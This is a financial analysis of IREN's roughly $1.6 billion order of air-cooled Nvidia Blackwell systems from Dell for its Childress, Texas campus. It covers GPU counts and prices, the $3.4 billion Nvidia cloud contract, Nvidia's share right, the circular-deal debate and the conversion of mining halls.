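# IREN's $1.6 billion purchase of Nvidia Blackwell systems from Dell for its Childress, Texas campus

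## IREN, the Childress campus and the business of renting out AI chips

On May 26, 2026, the data center company IREN agreed to buy about $1.6 billion of Nvidia computing systems from Dell, according to Reuters' *IREN to buy Blackwell systems from Dell for about $1.6 billion* (2026). IREN plans to install them in existing buildings on its Childress, Texas campus by early 2027 and use them to provide cloud services to Nvidia under a five-year, $3.4 billion contract.

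The systems contain graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do the arithmetic in training and running most AI models. Blackwell is the Nvidia GPU generation that includes the B200, B300 and GB300.

### From Bitcoin to AI

IREN, formerly Iris Energy, was a Bitcoin miner for most of its history. Miners run specialised machines that compete to add the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger, and the winner collects new bitcoin. Mining requires a building for the machines and very large amounts of cheap electricity, so a mining company that wants to grow has to become good at finding land with a grid connection. Daniel and William Roberts, the co-chief executives, founded the company around 2018. Daniel Roberts said on IREN's May 2026 results call that the founding was eight years earlier.

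Like a mining site, an AI data center needs land, power and a building. But mining machines use chips that can do only one kind of calculation and are useless for AI. A company that converts a mining hall therefore keeps the building and the grid connection and retires the machines. IREN (2026) reported in its May 7 results release that it had written down $140.4 million of assets for one quarter, most of it because of mining hardware it had taken out of service.

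In the quarter ending March 2026, the last full one before the Dell order, IREN had revenue of $144.8 million, with $111.2 million from Bitcoin mining and $33.6 million from its AI cloud business. At that pace, AI cloud would bring in about $134 million a year, roughly a twelfth of the $1.6 billion Dell order.

The change then happened quickly. The table uses IREN's figures for the first two quarters and those in Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln* for the next two. The June total is the sum of its two parts.

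| Quarter ended | Bitcoin mining ($m) | AI cloud ($m) | Total ($m) | AI cloud share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 167.4 | 17.3 | 184.7 | 9% |
| March 2026 | 111.2 | 33.6 | 144.8 | 23% |
| June 2026 | 67 | 71 | 138 | 51% |
| September 2026 | 28 | 200 | 228 | 88% |

Total revenue fell for two quarters and then rose. It fell partly because IREN has to stop mining in a hall before installing GPUs there, and the GPUs earn nothing until a customer accepts them. IREN attributed the March quarter's decline to this gap and to a lower Bitcoin price. IREN placed the Dell order in the June quarter, which had the lowest revenue of the four.

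### The Childress campus

IREN lists Childress as a 576-acre site with 750 megawatts (MW) of grid power. According to Data Center Map's *IREN Childress Campus*, the campus opened in April 2023 as a Bitcoin mine and gets its power through a 345-kilovolt transmission connection to the Texas grid, which ERCOT operates. The 750 MW is the total IREN has secured, of which about 450 MW was energized in early 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics.

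IREN's plans for 2026 and early 2027 depend heavily on Childress. The company has larger sites, including Sweetwater in Texas (2,000 MW) and one in Oklahoma (1,600 MW), but Sweetwater is still under construction and the Oklahoma site is in development. Its other working campuses, in British Columbia, are small. In May 2026, IREN aimed to reach $3.7 billion of annualized run-rate revenue (what its GPUs would bring in over a year at a given price) by the end of the year, and it expected $1.9 billion of that to come from one customer at Childress, Microsoft.

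Companies count megawatts in two ways. Gross megawatts are all the power a site draws, including what goes to fans, pumps and electrical losses. IT megawatts are the part that reaches the computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is gross power divided by IT power. For example, a hall with a PUE of 1.25 would need 100 gross MW to feed 80 IT MW of computers. The 750 MW at Childress is gross power, while the 50 MW usually quoted for each of the new Microsoft buildings is IT power. Four such buildings therefore use more than 200 of the 750 MW.

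Those new buildings, named Horizon 1 to Horizon 4, are liquid-cooled. Liquid cooling carries heat away through pipes that run right up to the chips, while air cooling uses fans to move air through the servers. Liquid removes heat far better, so an operator can pack more chips into each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. IREN's early plan for Horizon 1 allowed for 200 kilowatts per rack, according to Data Center Dynamics.

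IREN built the older data centers on the same campus for mining, and the Dell machines will go into 60 MW of them. The machines are air-cooled, so IREN can install them without first piping liquid to every chip. IREN's 2027 expansion plan also includes two more buildings, Horizon 5 and 6, along with the air-cooled halls at Childress and the first phase of Sweetwater.

### How GPU rental works

Daniel Roberts said on IREN's August 2026 results call that a grid connection gains value when it has a data center, more when the data center has GPUs, and more again when the company adds services for customers. He said most companies in this market have to rent at least one of those layers, while IREN owns all of them.

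Securing power is the first step, and it is slow. A company has to find land near a strong transmission line, get approval to draw power from it and build substations to lower the voltage. The rules can also change in the meantime. IREN warns investors about the risk from ERCOT's announced changes to how it approves connections for very large users.

The company then builds or converts a hall, which costs a great deal before any customer pays. In the March quarter, IREN spent $949 million on property, plant and equipment other than computers and $406 million on computer hardware, together more than nine times the quarter's revenue.

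The GPUs come next. They arrive in servers, which need storage and fast networking to work as one cluster. Commissioning means installing, connecting and testing the cluster until the customer can accept it. A company can pay for the GPUs with its own cash, a prepayment from the customer, or GPU financing, which is debt that the company repays with revenue from the contract the GPUs serve. In August 2026, IREN (2026) reported $2.8 billion of GPU financings, enough to cover 90% of the cost of the GPUs concerned.

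The rent comes in only after that. It is priced by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a year's revenue is the number of GPUs, times 8,760, times the share of hours that customers pay for, times the hourly price.

In May 2026, IREN expected about $1.8 billion a year in revenue from about 74,000 GPUs in British Columbia and at Childress, excluding the Microsoft contract. That is about $24,300 per GPU per year, which works out to an average price of $2.78 an hour if customers paid for every hour, or $3.09 if they paid for 90% of hours. IREN gives neither its price nor its utilization, and the 74,000 GPUs are probably a mix of older and newer models, so this average is a poor guide to what a single Blackwell GPU rents for.

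Most of the large deals in this business run for several years, and IREN's contracts with Microsoft and Nvidia both last five. Long contracts appeal to IREN because it has to buy the machines at the start and earns the money back slowly, while rental prices can fall as newer chips come out. A signed contract moves part of that risk to the customer, but IREN warns that even GPUs under contract may not yield the hours or the prices it expects. IREN has also signed multi-year contracts with AI firms such as Cohere, Perplexity and Figure AI, and with a leading AI laboratory that it would not name on the August call.

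Running costs alone can make GPU rental look more profitable than it is. In the March quarter, IREN reported $33.6 million of AI cloud revenue and only $4.6 million in direct costs of providing the service. Those direct costs exclude depreciation, the yearly share of what the buildings and machines cost, which is a very large expense for a company that rents out expensive hardware with a limited life. Depreciation and amortization (the same charge for intangible assets) came to $121.2 million that quarter across the whole company, including mining.

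The level of service also varies. With bare metal, the provider rents out only the machines, and the customer supplies the software and engineers. A managed service includes the software and the staff who keep the cluster running. In a July release about two new executives, IREN (2026) listed both among its products and divided its business into data centers, compute and software.

The Nvidia contract is for a managed service, as Verdict noted in its report on the Dell order. This is the part of the business in which IREN had the least experience. When it announced the contract in May 2026, it said that Mirantis, a cloud software company it had agreed to buy, would help deliver the service. IREN completed that purchase in August, about three months after it had sold the service (IREN, 2026).

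### Who does what

Dell is selling IREN the systems as finished equipment that includes the GPUs, servers, storage and networking. IREN will own the machines and run them at Childress.

Nvidia is both a supplier and a customer in this arrangement. It designs the GPUs inside Dell's systems, so part of the money that IREN pays Dell will reach Nvidia. Nvidia will then pay IREN an average of about $0.7 billion a year to use the systems, under a five-year, $3.4 billion contract. Reuters named Dell as the other party to that contract, but IREN had named Nvidia when it announced the deal on May 7.

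Nvidia may also become a part-owner of IREN. Along with the contract, it received a five-year right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each, or $2.1 billion if used in full. The two companies also agreed to work together on up to 5 gigawatts (5,000 MW) of data centers built to Nvidia's designs. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nvidia strategic partnership with IREN targets 5G Watts AI infrastructure buildout* describes Sweetwater as the intended flagship of that plan. The plan is much larger and looser than the Childress order, which covers 60 MW and one contract.

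Microsoft's four buildings at Childress are under construction in the same months that IREN has to get the Dell machines ready, and the same management is responsible for both projects. Microsoft has no part in the Dell purchase.

### Main events, November 2025 to December 2026

- **November 3, 2025:** IREN announced a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with AI cloud capacity. Brandon How of Capital Brief reported later that week that IREN was planning an expansion to 140,000 GPUs.
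- **May 7, 2026:** IREN announced the $3.4 billion Nvidia contract, the 5-gigawatt partnership and Nvidia's right to buy shares, together with its March-quarter results.
- **May 26, 2026:** IREN agreed to buy the air-cooled Blackwell systems from Dell.
- **August 4, 2026:** IREN announced that it had completed the purchase of Mirantis.
- **August 27, 2026:** IREN reported its full-year results, with $4 billion of annualized revenue under contract for its 2026 capacity and $1 billion from GPUs already in service. The Nvidia contract, due to start in 2027, is not in either figure. That month The Energy Mag reported that IREN had delivered Horizon 1 to Microsoft and was commissioning Horizon 2, with Horizons 3 and 4 due in the fourth quarter.
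- **November 5, 2026:** IREN warned in a filing that a design change requested by a customer, along with supplier timing, could delay its goal of more than $4 billion of annualized revenue in operation until the end of February 2027. The target date was by then January 31, 2027, and before that it had been the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026).
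- **December 4, 2026:** EconoTimes reported the January 31 target as still in place. It put IREN's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts but has not yet earned, at $20.3 billion, and the capital spending still planned for the fiscal year to June 2027 at $15 billion.

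## What IREN agreed to buy from Dell

IREN (2026) announced the Dell purchase on May 26 under a headline about its new revenue target of $4.4 billion a year, and disclosed only a few of the terms.

According to Reuters, the price of about $1.6 billion covers ancillary equipment, integration services and warranties as well as the GPUs, servers, storage and networking. Integration usually means the supplier mounts the servers in racks, wires them together and tests them before handover. Some of the hardware will fail during a five-year contract, so the warranties matter, but IREN did not say how long they last. The list does not include electricity or work on the data halls.

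IREN is targeting early 2027 for commissioning and has not named a month. When it announced the contract on May 7, it gave the target as a "ramp from early 2027" (IREN, 2026), which suggests that the GPUs will enter service in stages. If so, the contract's revenue will also build up in stages.

### Dell is the seller and Nvidia is the customer

Reuters mistakenly described the $3.4 billion contract as one "with Dell", while Verdict correctly named Nvidia as the customer.

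The wording of IREN's announcement probably caused the mistake. Its opening sentence named Dell as the seller and mentioned a "previously announced" cloud contract without naming the customer. A reader who had missed the May 7 news could easily think Dell was also the customer.

Nvidia is the customer, so IREN's income from the machines depends on Nvidia's ability to pay, not Dell's. Mistaking Dell for the customer would imply that Dell is selling machines to IREN and then renting them back.

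### Payment after shipment

IREN pays for the systems after they ship, according to Verdict, or after delivery, according to Reuters. IREN has not disclosed how long it has to pay, or whether it pays all at once or in instalments.

Under IREN's terms, Dell has to fund the months it spends obtaining parts and building the machines. A deposit paid with the order would have tied up IREN's money during that time. The benefit to IREN can be roughly estimated using the 9% interest rate on a $2.4 billion GPU loan for another site, which IREN reported in August 2026. At that rate, a 25% deposit on the Dell order, paid six months before shipment, would cost about $18 million in interest, or around 1% of the price.

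The extra time may be worth more than the interest. IREN was still arranging GPU financing when it announced the deal. Paying after shipment gives it months to find a lender, though IREN must pay even if it hasn't found one by then.

Even though IREN pays Dell after shipment, it may have to pay before its customer starts paying rent. *GPU Cluster Acceptance, Explained* (Sean, 2026) describes how the monthly fee in GPU rental starts on the day the customer accepts the cluster. If Dell's bill fell due 30 days after shipment and acceptance took 90 days, IREN would have to finance the full $1.6 billion for two months without any fees from those machines. At 9% annual interest, that would cost about $24 million. A failed acceptance test would delay the fees further.

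### How many GPUs $1.6 billion buys

IREN did not disclose the model or number of GPUs. The systems are air-cooled, which rules out the GB300, which IREN is installing in the liquid-cooled buildings for Microsoft. That leaves the B200 and the newer B300.

The number can be estimated from the power supply. IREN plans to use 60 MW of existing data centers for the contract. The first estimate assumes that this is gross power and that the GPUs are B200s:

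1. Dividing 60 MW by a PUE of 1.1 leaves about 54.5 MW for the computing equipment.
2. Each B200 needs about 1.93 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server, storage and networking. Dividing 54.5 MW by 1.93 kW gives about 28,000 GPUs.
3. Dividing $1.6 billion by that number gives about $57,000 per GPU, with everything included.

The PUE of 1.1 comes from a 2025 IREN release, which used it to plan the company's sites in British Columbia. Texas is hotter and cooling there takes more power, so 1.1 may be too low for Childress. A PUE of 1.2 would reduce the estimate to about 26,000 GPUs.

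The same release also implies a lower number. IREN estimated that 160 MW in British Columbia could hold more than 60,000 Blackwell GPUs, based on Nvidia's reference design for the B200. At that ratio, 60 MW would hold more than 22,500. That is up to 2.4 kW per GPU, so IREN either left a margin or counted more supporting equipment.

If the GPUs are B300s, there are probably fewer of them. The B300 is more powerful than the B200, and if it uses 10% more electricity, the halls could hold about 25,700. IREN's March 2026 order for B300s worked out at about $70,000 per GPU, and at that price $1.6 billion would buy about 23,000.

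| Assumption | GPUs | Cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| B200 at 1.93 kW, 60 MW gross | 28,000 | $57,000 |
| B200 at 1.93 kW, 60 MW IT | 31,000 | $51,000 |
| IREN's 2025 planning ratio, 60 MW gross | 22,500 or more | $71,000 or less |
| B300 at 10% more power than the B200, 60 MW gross | 25,700 | $62,000 |
| B300 at the March 2026 price | 23,000 | $70,000 |

If the 60 MW is IT power, the cost per B200 is $51,000, more than a quarter below what IREN had agreed to pay per B300 in March. That low price makes this reading less likely, though a B200 should cost less than a B300. A range of 23,000 to 28,000 GPUs seems reasonable. The lower end fits better if IREN bought B300s again, which is plausible because it had ordered them for the same kind of air-cooled hall twelve weeks earlier.

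### IREN's earlier orders

The May order is the smallest of three large hardware purchases IREN made in about seven months. In November 2025, it agreed to buy systems from Dell for about $5.8 billion to serve its Microsoft contract. According to *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, the contract requires 76,000 GB300 GPUs in four phases of 19,000, which puts the cost at about $76,000 per GPU. Microsoft agreed to prepay about $1.9 billion, a third of the capital cost.

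In March 2026, IREN (2026) announced agreements to buy more than 50,000 B300s. It put the additional capital spending at about $3.5 billion, including servers, storage, networking and labor. It did not name the seller, so some or all of the order may have gone to companies other than Dell. The payment terms were the same as in May, with IREN paying after shipment.

| Order | Seller | GPU model | GPUs | Cost | Cost per GPU |
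|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Dell | GB300, liquid-cooled | 76,000 | $5.8bn | $76,000 |
| March 2026 | Not named | B300, air-cooled | Over 50,000 | $3.5bn | Up to $70,000 |
| May 2026 | Dell | Blackwell, air-cooled | 23,000–28,000 (estimate) | $1.6bn | $57,000–$70,000 (estimate) |

These costs per GPU are only roughly comparable. GB300 systems link 72 GPUs in one rack and include Nvidia's central processors, so the buyer gets more for each GPU. The March figure includes labor, while the May price includes warranties and integration.

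The March order was also riskier for IREN, which placed it before it had customers for all of the machines. IREN argued that buying early would keep deployments on schedule while it negotiated with customers. If they had not signed, it would have had expensive hardware and no income from it. In May, IREN announced the customer first and the purchase 19 days later.

The Dell machines add to the fleet IREN was already planning. The March order was to bring that fleet to 150,000 GPUs, the number on which IREN based its earlier revenue target of $3.7 billion. The May order would raise the total to roughly 173,000 to 178,000.

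### Buying complete systems from one supplier

For air-cooled systems, Nvidia supplies boards with eight connected GPUs to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which build the rest of the machine. Nvidia does not usually sell loose chips to cloud companies. At eight GPUs per server, IREN's order comes to roughly 2,900 to 3,500 servers.

The largest cloud companies design their own servers and hire manufacturers to build them. This can save money at a large enough scale, but it takes a big engineering team. IREN was mainly a Bitcoin miner until 2026, and its headcount nearly tripled in the year to June. Buying complete systems means paying Dell's profit margin, but it lets IREN leave much of the design and testing to Dell and makes Dell responsible if the servers, switches and storage do not work together.

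When IREN announced the order, co-chief executive Daniel Roberts gave another reason, saying that the relationship with Dell secures hardware at the scale and speed the market demands. That is plausible when GPUs are scarce, since a supplier has good reason to favor a customer that has already ordered $5.8 billion of equipment. But IREN has not published delivery times from other suppliers, so outsiders cannot tell how much faster Dell is.

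The two Dell orders total $7.4 billion, more than ten times IREN's revenue of $707 million in the year to June 2026. IREN will use the systems to fulfill its contracts with Microsoft and Nvidia, so a production problem at Dell could delay both.

Prices are another risk. In its August results, IREN warned that suppliers might raise prices even on orders it had already placed, and that it could not always pass the increase on to customers. The warning covers suppliers in general, and IREN has not said whether Dell can change the price of this order. A 5% increase would add $80 million.

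IREN warned in the same release that missing a contract's schedule could reduce or delay payments, make IREN liable for damages or allow the customer to terminate the contract.

A second server maker would protect IREN from trouble at Dell but not from a shortage of Nvidia chips, which every supplier of these systems needs. It helps that Nvidia is the customer and wants to use these machines itself, because that gives it a reason to make sure Dell has the GPUs to build them.

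### The order since May

As of early December 2026, IREN does not appear to have announced any change to the order's size, price or delivery. It has not said whether Dell has started shipping. Commissioning is scheduled for early 2027, so much of the $1.6 billion will probably fall due in the fiscal year ending June 2027.

The delay that IREN disclosed in November concerns machines outside this purchase. According to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the November 5 results call, Microsoft asked to change the network design of its deployment so that it could serve the newest AI models. Roberts said on the call that the extra capital cost was negligible and that IREN would owe no penalties for the change.

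## The Nvidia cloud contract the machines will serve

Under the contract of May 7, 2026, Nvidia will rent the Dell machines for its own AI and research work. The company trains AI models, including the Nemotron family, but has not said which projects will run at Childress.

According to Edge Infrastructure Review's *IREN lands $3.4B NVIDIA AI cloud deal as neocloud battle intensifies*, IREN will work with Mirantis to supply the software that manages the cluster. IREN's May release gives no hourly price, GPU count or penalty for late delivery.

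### Mirantis and the software

Mirantis sells software and support to companies that run their own clouds. It became known for its work with OpenStack and Kubernetes, two open-source systems for managing large groups of servers. In a GPU cluster, this kind of orchestration software assigns jobs to machines, restarts work when a server fails and keeps each team's work separate.

IREN took only a modest risk by selling the service before it owned Mirantis, because it could have hired Mirantis as a supplier if the purchase had fallen through. Co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said the contract demonstrated that IREN could deliver fully managed cloud services, but in May it was evidence only that IREN could sell them.

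Nvidia is an unusual customer for a managed service because it is very large and has its own cluster software. In IREN's *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief commercial officer Kent Draper said that the largest cloud companies and AI labs generally prefer bare metal, while smaller developers and ordinary businesses value the orchestration layer.

On the same August call, Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs asked whether Mirantis had helped win any of the deals IREN had signed or was negotiating. Draper described the customers Mirantis could attract and the services it could make possible, such as renting GPUs on demand, but did not name a contract. Nvidia had that day certified Mirantis's hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones. The certification is some evidence that the software works with Nvidia's hardware. The Childress cluster, which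 Nvidia's researchers will use, will be a harder test.

### The implied price

The contract averages $680 million a year, or $11.3 million per megawatt across 60 MW. If the 60 MW is gross capacity, the annual price is about $12.5 million per megawatt of IT load at a PUE of 1.1 and $13.6 million at a PUE of 1.2.

At an estimated 28,000 GPUs, Nvidia would pay about $24,300 per GPU per year, or $2.77 an hour. With 23,000 GPUs, it would pay $3.37 an hour. Both figures assume that Nvidia pays for every hour of the year, including when the machines are idle.

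Duprey (2026), in *IREN’s AI Pricing Is Exploding*, put the Microsoft contract at $9.70 million per MW and the Nvidia contract at $11.33 million. On IT power alone, the price per MW rose by between 29% and 40% in six months. Duprey's figures show a rise of only 17% because the Microsoft figure uses IT power and the Nvidia figure uses the stated 60 MW, which is probably gross.

Per GPU, however, Nvidia may be paying anything from 5% less to 16% more than Microsoft, whose contract works out at about $2.91 per GPU-hour for 76,000 GPUs. The GB300 systems built for Microsoft use more power per GPU, which lowers their price per megawatt. Nvidia therefore agreed to pay roughly what Microsoft pays per GPU, for less capable hardware and a fuller service.

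### Why later customers paid more

IREN's prices rose quickly after May. The table shows annual revenue per IT MW.

| Contract | Length | Price per IT MW |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2025 | 5 years | $9.7m |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | 5 years | $12.5m–$13.6m (estimate) |
| Signed July–September 2026 | 5 years | About $17m |
| Signed July–September 2026 | 3 years | $19m–$23m |
| Signed after September 2026 | 5 years | $22m |
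| Signed after September 2026 | Short-term | Over $40m |

The last four rows come from 金融界's account of the November results call. In August, IREN also reported active discussions at about $25 million, but by November the highest multi-year price it had reported signing was $23 million.

At $17 million per IT MW, the capacity Nvidia is renting would bring in about $930 million a year instead of $680 million. At $22 million, it would bring in $1.2 billion. Given the B200's power needs, those prices work out to about $3.75 and $4.85 per GPU-hour.

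Timing probably explains most of the gap to the $17 million price. On the August call, Roberts said that five-year prices had risen about 70% since November. A 70% increase on Microsoft's $9.7 million gives $16.5 million, close to the $17 million in the table. If prices rose at a steady rate between those dates, a five-year contract signed in early May would have cost about $13.5 million per IT MW. Nvidia's estimated price is at or slightly below that level. This calculation relies on a few contracts and on IREN's own account of its prices.

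Better hardware does not seem to explain the rise. According to 金融界, Roberts said that most of the recent signings were for air-cooled capacity at Childress, the same kind that Nvidia will use. IREN also signed multi-year contracts for H100 GPUs, from the generation before Blackwell, at twice their original price.

Nvidia's credit rating may account for a small part of the gap. Roberts said that IREN borrows at about 6% to buy GPUs for customers with investment-grade ratings and at about 9% for others. The lower rate would save IREN at most $48 million a year on the full $1.6 billion Dell order, or about $0.9 million per IT MW, compared with a gap of about $4 million between Nvidia's price and $17 million.

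Prepayment makes the comparison worse for IREN. A customer that pays in advance would normally expect a discount, since its money replaces a loan. IREN's recent customers were prepaying 45% to 55% of the GPU cost in August, and the new five-year contracts reported in November included prepayments of about 90%. Neither IREN nor Nvidia has announced a prepayment under their contract. If Nvidia is not making one, later customers agreed to higher prices and to payment terms that are better for IREN. A 90% prepayment on the Dell order would be $1.44 billion, which at 9% interest would save IREN about $130 million in the first year.

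The remaining possibility, that the contract uses much less than 54 IT MW, is unlikely because it implies too high a price per GPU. Roberts said in August that IREN had kept its headline figures simple and conservative, with 300 gross MW for 200 MW of IT load. At that ratio, 60 gross MW would supply 40 IT MW, and Nvidia would be paying $17 million per IT MW, the same as the later five-year price. But 40 IT MW would run only about 20,700 B200s. The Dell systems would then cost about $77,000 per GPU, well above the roughly $70,000 IREN paid for more powerful B300s in March.

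IREN therefore probably sold this capacity for less than it could have charged six months later. The sale could still have been a reasonable decision in May, when IREN could not know that prices would keep climbing. Buying the systems later would also have cost more. IREN's chief financial officer, Anthony Lewis, said in August that he expected data center and GPU costs to rise by about 15% to 20%.

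### Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares

Nvidia has the right to buy 30 million IREN shares at $70 each. The right vests as GPUs are deployed, and Nvidia can buy all the shares only once the total reaches 600,000 GPUs. After the Dell order, IREN planned a fleet of about 175,000, which it would have to more than triple to reach that total. The share purchase is also subject to regulatory conditions, according to IREN's May release.

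If Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares vested evenly and the Dell machines counted towards it, those machines would let Nvidia buy between 1.1 and 1.4 million shares, for at most $98 million. The companies' announcements do not set out the vesting steps.

BTW Media described the arrangement as a way for Nvidia to gain influence over AI infrastructure without committing the full investment upfront. That description is fair, and Nvidia has little at stake so far. IREN closed at $18.03 on November 5, 2026, after falling about 17% that day, so at $70 a share Nvidia would have paid almost four times the market price.

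The right could still be valuable. If it had fully vested and IREN's shares reached $100, Nvidia could buy $3 billion of stock for $2.1 billion. The $900 million gain would work much like a rebate of about a quarter of everything Nvidia is due to pay under the cloud contract. IREN's other shareholders would bear the cost, because the company would be selling stock below its market price.

NVIDIA (2026) described the 5-gigawatt partnership as something the companies "intend" to do over time, with no schedule or purchase commitment.

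In the same announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that building AI systems at scale requires close integration of computing, networking, software, power and operations, and that IREN brings scale and infrastructure expertise. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to help, because it cannot sell GPUs to companies that have no powered buildings to put them in.

### The argument over circular deals

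Critics call arrangements like Nvidia's with IREN circular, because money a chip maker pays out can return to it as sales. They worry that the chip maker is funding demand for its own products, so its revenue overstates demand from outside customers.

Two well-known investors made this case in late 2025. Michael Burry, who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, wrote on X that almost all the customers in the AI boom were funded by their dealers. Jim Chanos, who bet against Enron before it collapsed, asked why sellers kept subsidizing buyers if demand for computing was really infinite. Both were writing about the industry as a whole, months before IREN signed with Nvidia.

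The usual comparison is with Lucent, a telephone equipment maker that lent customers money to buy its products in the late 1990s and lost heavily when many of those customers failed. Nvidia replied in a November 2025 memo to analysts that, unlike Lucent, it does not rely on such vendor financing to increase its revenue. It added that the companies it invests in raise most of their money from others.

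IREN disclosed in a regulatory filing that it must pay Dell in installments within 30 days of each batch shipping.

| Payment | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| IREN to Dell | $1.6bn | Within 30 days of each shipment |
| Dell to Nvidia, for GPUs and other parts | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia to IREN, for the cloud service | $3.4bn | Over five years, from early 2027 |
| Nvidia to IREN, for shares | Up to $2.1bn | Only if Nvidia uses its right |

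Even if every dollar of the Dell order reached Nvidia, Nvidia would pay $1.8 billion more in rent over the whole contract than it received in sales. It gets computing in return, and part of the rent covers IREN's electricity, buildings and staff. If Nvidia only wanted to inflate its sales, it could do so more cheaply.

The price also counts against the idea of a subsidy. The simplest way for Nvidia to subsidize IREN would be to pay more than the market rate. Under US accounting rules, a seller that buys something from its customers, or from companies further down the supply chain, must subtract any amount it pays above fair value from its own revenue. Nvidia's estimated price was close to the market rate in May and well below it by November.

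Chanos's complaint about sellers subsidizing buyers does not fit the share right either, because IREN, the buyer of the chips, gave the right to Nvidia. The complaint does fit the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, in which AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire AMD shares as it deployed more AMD chips. Any money Nvidia pays for IREN shares would also be small compared with the cost of the hardware. Buying 600,000 GPUs at $57,000 to $70,000 each would cost $34 billion to $42 billion, and Nvidia's $2.1 billion would cover about 5% or 6% of that.

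The criticism is stronger on timing. Nvidia can record its chip sales when the hardware is sold, while spreading its rental costs over five years. If two-thirds of the Dell price reaches Nvidia, it would have about $1.1 billion of sales at the start and take about 19 months to pay the same amount in rent. Nvidia had revenue of more than $200 billion in its last full fiscal year, so this contract barely changes its results, but many such contracts would make current sales look better relative to current costs.

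Nvidia also supports the purchase with its credit. According to 金融界, Lewis said in November that IREN's near-term priorities included raising debt for air-cooled GPUs at Childress, backed by its contracts with Nvidia and a leading AI lab. Lenders would rely on Nvidia's promise to pay rent, and IREN could use their money to buy Nvidia's chips. Unlike Lucent, Nvidia would not be the lender, but its promise would still help finance the sale of its own chips. Lewis also said in August that Nvidia was setting up ventures with six large investors to finance AI computing, which would bring it closer to the vendor financing it says it does not rely on.

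IREN could probably have rented these 60 MW to another customer, in which case the contract added little to Nvidia's own sales. IREN had placed its March order without customers for all of the machines, and it later rented similar capacity at Childress for more than Nvidia is paying.

By the end of 2024, Nvidia had invested in three of those other IREN customers, Cohere, Perplexity and Figure AI, so some of the rent they pay may come from Nvidia's money. But other investors supplied most of these companies' funding, so the high rents are still reasonable evidence of demand from outside Nvidia.

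### What Nvidia has paid so far

Nvidia has probably paid IREN little or nothing under the contract. The service has not started, and neither company has announced a prepayment or a purchase of shares under the $70 right. Until the rent begins, IREN is spending money on this deal, and part of that money goes to Nvidia.

IREN's backlog in November 2026 also indicates that it had yet to earn essentially the whole Nvidia contract. The backlog was $20.3 billion, up 22% in a quarter, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for $3.4 billion of that, or 17%. This does not rule out a prepayment, because money received in advance stays in the backlog until IREN provides the service.

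Microsoft accounted for another 47%, which leaves about $7.3 billion for all other customers. Nvidia's share of the backlog fell from about 20% three months earlier because IREN signed other customers.

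## Converted mining halls and new buildings at Childress

IREN is adding AI capacity at Childress by converting old mining halls, where the Dell machines will go, and constructing new liquid-cooled buildings for Microsoft. The new buildings hold more capable hardware, but in November 2026 they were at least a month behind schedule.

### What changes when a mining hall takes GPUs

According to The Energy Mag, IREN retired its older miners to reuse the electrical infrastructure and building shells. Most of the other equipment inside the buildings has to change.

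IREN will first remove the mining machines. A modern one draws about 3.5 kW, so 60 MW would run roughly 17,000 of them. In their place, IREN will install an estimated 2,900 to 3,500 Dell servers, each of which needs about 15 kW, including its share of the storage and networking.

The substation and large transformers can stay because they work the same way for miners and GPU servers, but the wiring inside the hall usually has to be replaced. A miner runs from a single power feed, while a GPU server has several power supplies, which operators normally split between two feeds so that the server keeps running if one feed fails. A rack of four servers draws about 60 kW, so it also needs much heavier cables and breakers than a shelf of miners.

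Backup power matters much more for AI training than for mining. When the power fails, a training job spread over thousands of GPUs loses all the work since its last saved copy, while a miner only loses earnings until the power returns. Operators therefore add batteries for short interruptions and often generators for long ones. Some put only the storage, network and control systems on batteries, which is far cheaper than protecting every GPU.

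The biggest advantage of a converted mining hall is that it already moves air on the scale GPUs need. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so 60 MW of GPUs warms the air about as much as 60 MW of mining machines did. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through the servers, removing 54.5 MW of heat takes about 3,000 cubic meters of air per second, which is more than an Olympic swimming pool holds.

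However, servers need cleaner and cooler air than mining machines, which tolerate dust and summer heat. The recommended intake temperature for servers is usually 18°C to 27°C, and summer afternoons in Childress often pass 35°C. A converted hall needs filters, barriers that keep hot exhaust away from the intakes, and some form of cooling for the hottest months. The filters resist airflow, so the fans use more power and the PUE rises.

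The network is almost entirely new. Mining machines exchange very little data and can share an ordinary internet connection, but GPUs that train one model together exchange data constantly. A common design, with three layers of switches and full speed between any two GPUs, needs about three cables per GPU. For 23,000 to 28,000 GPUs, that is about 70,000 to 84,000 cables to lay, label and test. One bad cable can slow a job that runs across the whole cluster.

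The storage equipment, which is included in the Dell order, is also new. It has to feed training data to thousands of GPUs at once and save copies of a model quickly. Security has to improve too, because a thief in Nvidia's hall might reach an unreleased model, whereas a mining hall holds only machines to steal. Customers with valuable data usually want controlled doors, cameras, visitor records and outside audits.

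### Why IREN calls air-cooled capacity quick and cheap

IREN's argument for air cooling is that it can use the buildings and power it already has and avoid installing liquid cooling. It can also convert the campus one hall at a time, so that mining continues to bring in revenue in one hall while electricians work in the next.

IREN first tried converting mining halls in Canada. According to AllMind's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, management said in November 2025 that it expected to move its Mackenzie and Canal Flats sites in British Columbia from miners to GPUs with "similar efficiency and speed" to an earlier conversion. Converting these halls is useful practice for Childress, although British Columbia's cooler weather makes them easier to cool.

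Speed matters more than savings on the hall. The Dell systems cost about $27 million for each of the 60 MW, so even a large saving on the hall would be small compared with the cost of the hardware. The Nvidia contract averages about $57 million of revenue a month, or nearly $1 million per MW, so starting three months earlier would bring forward about $170 million of revenue, before running costs.

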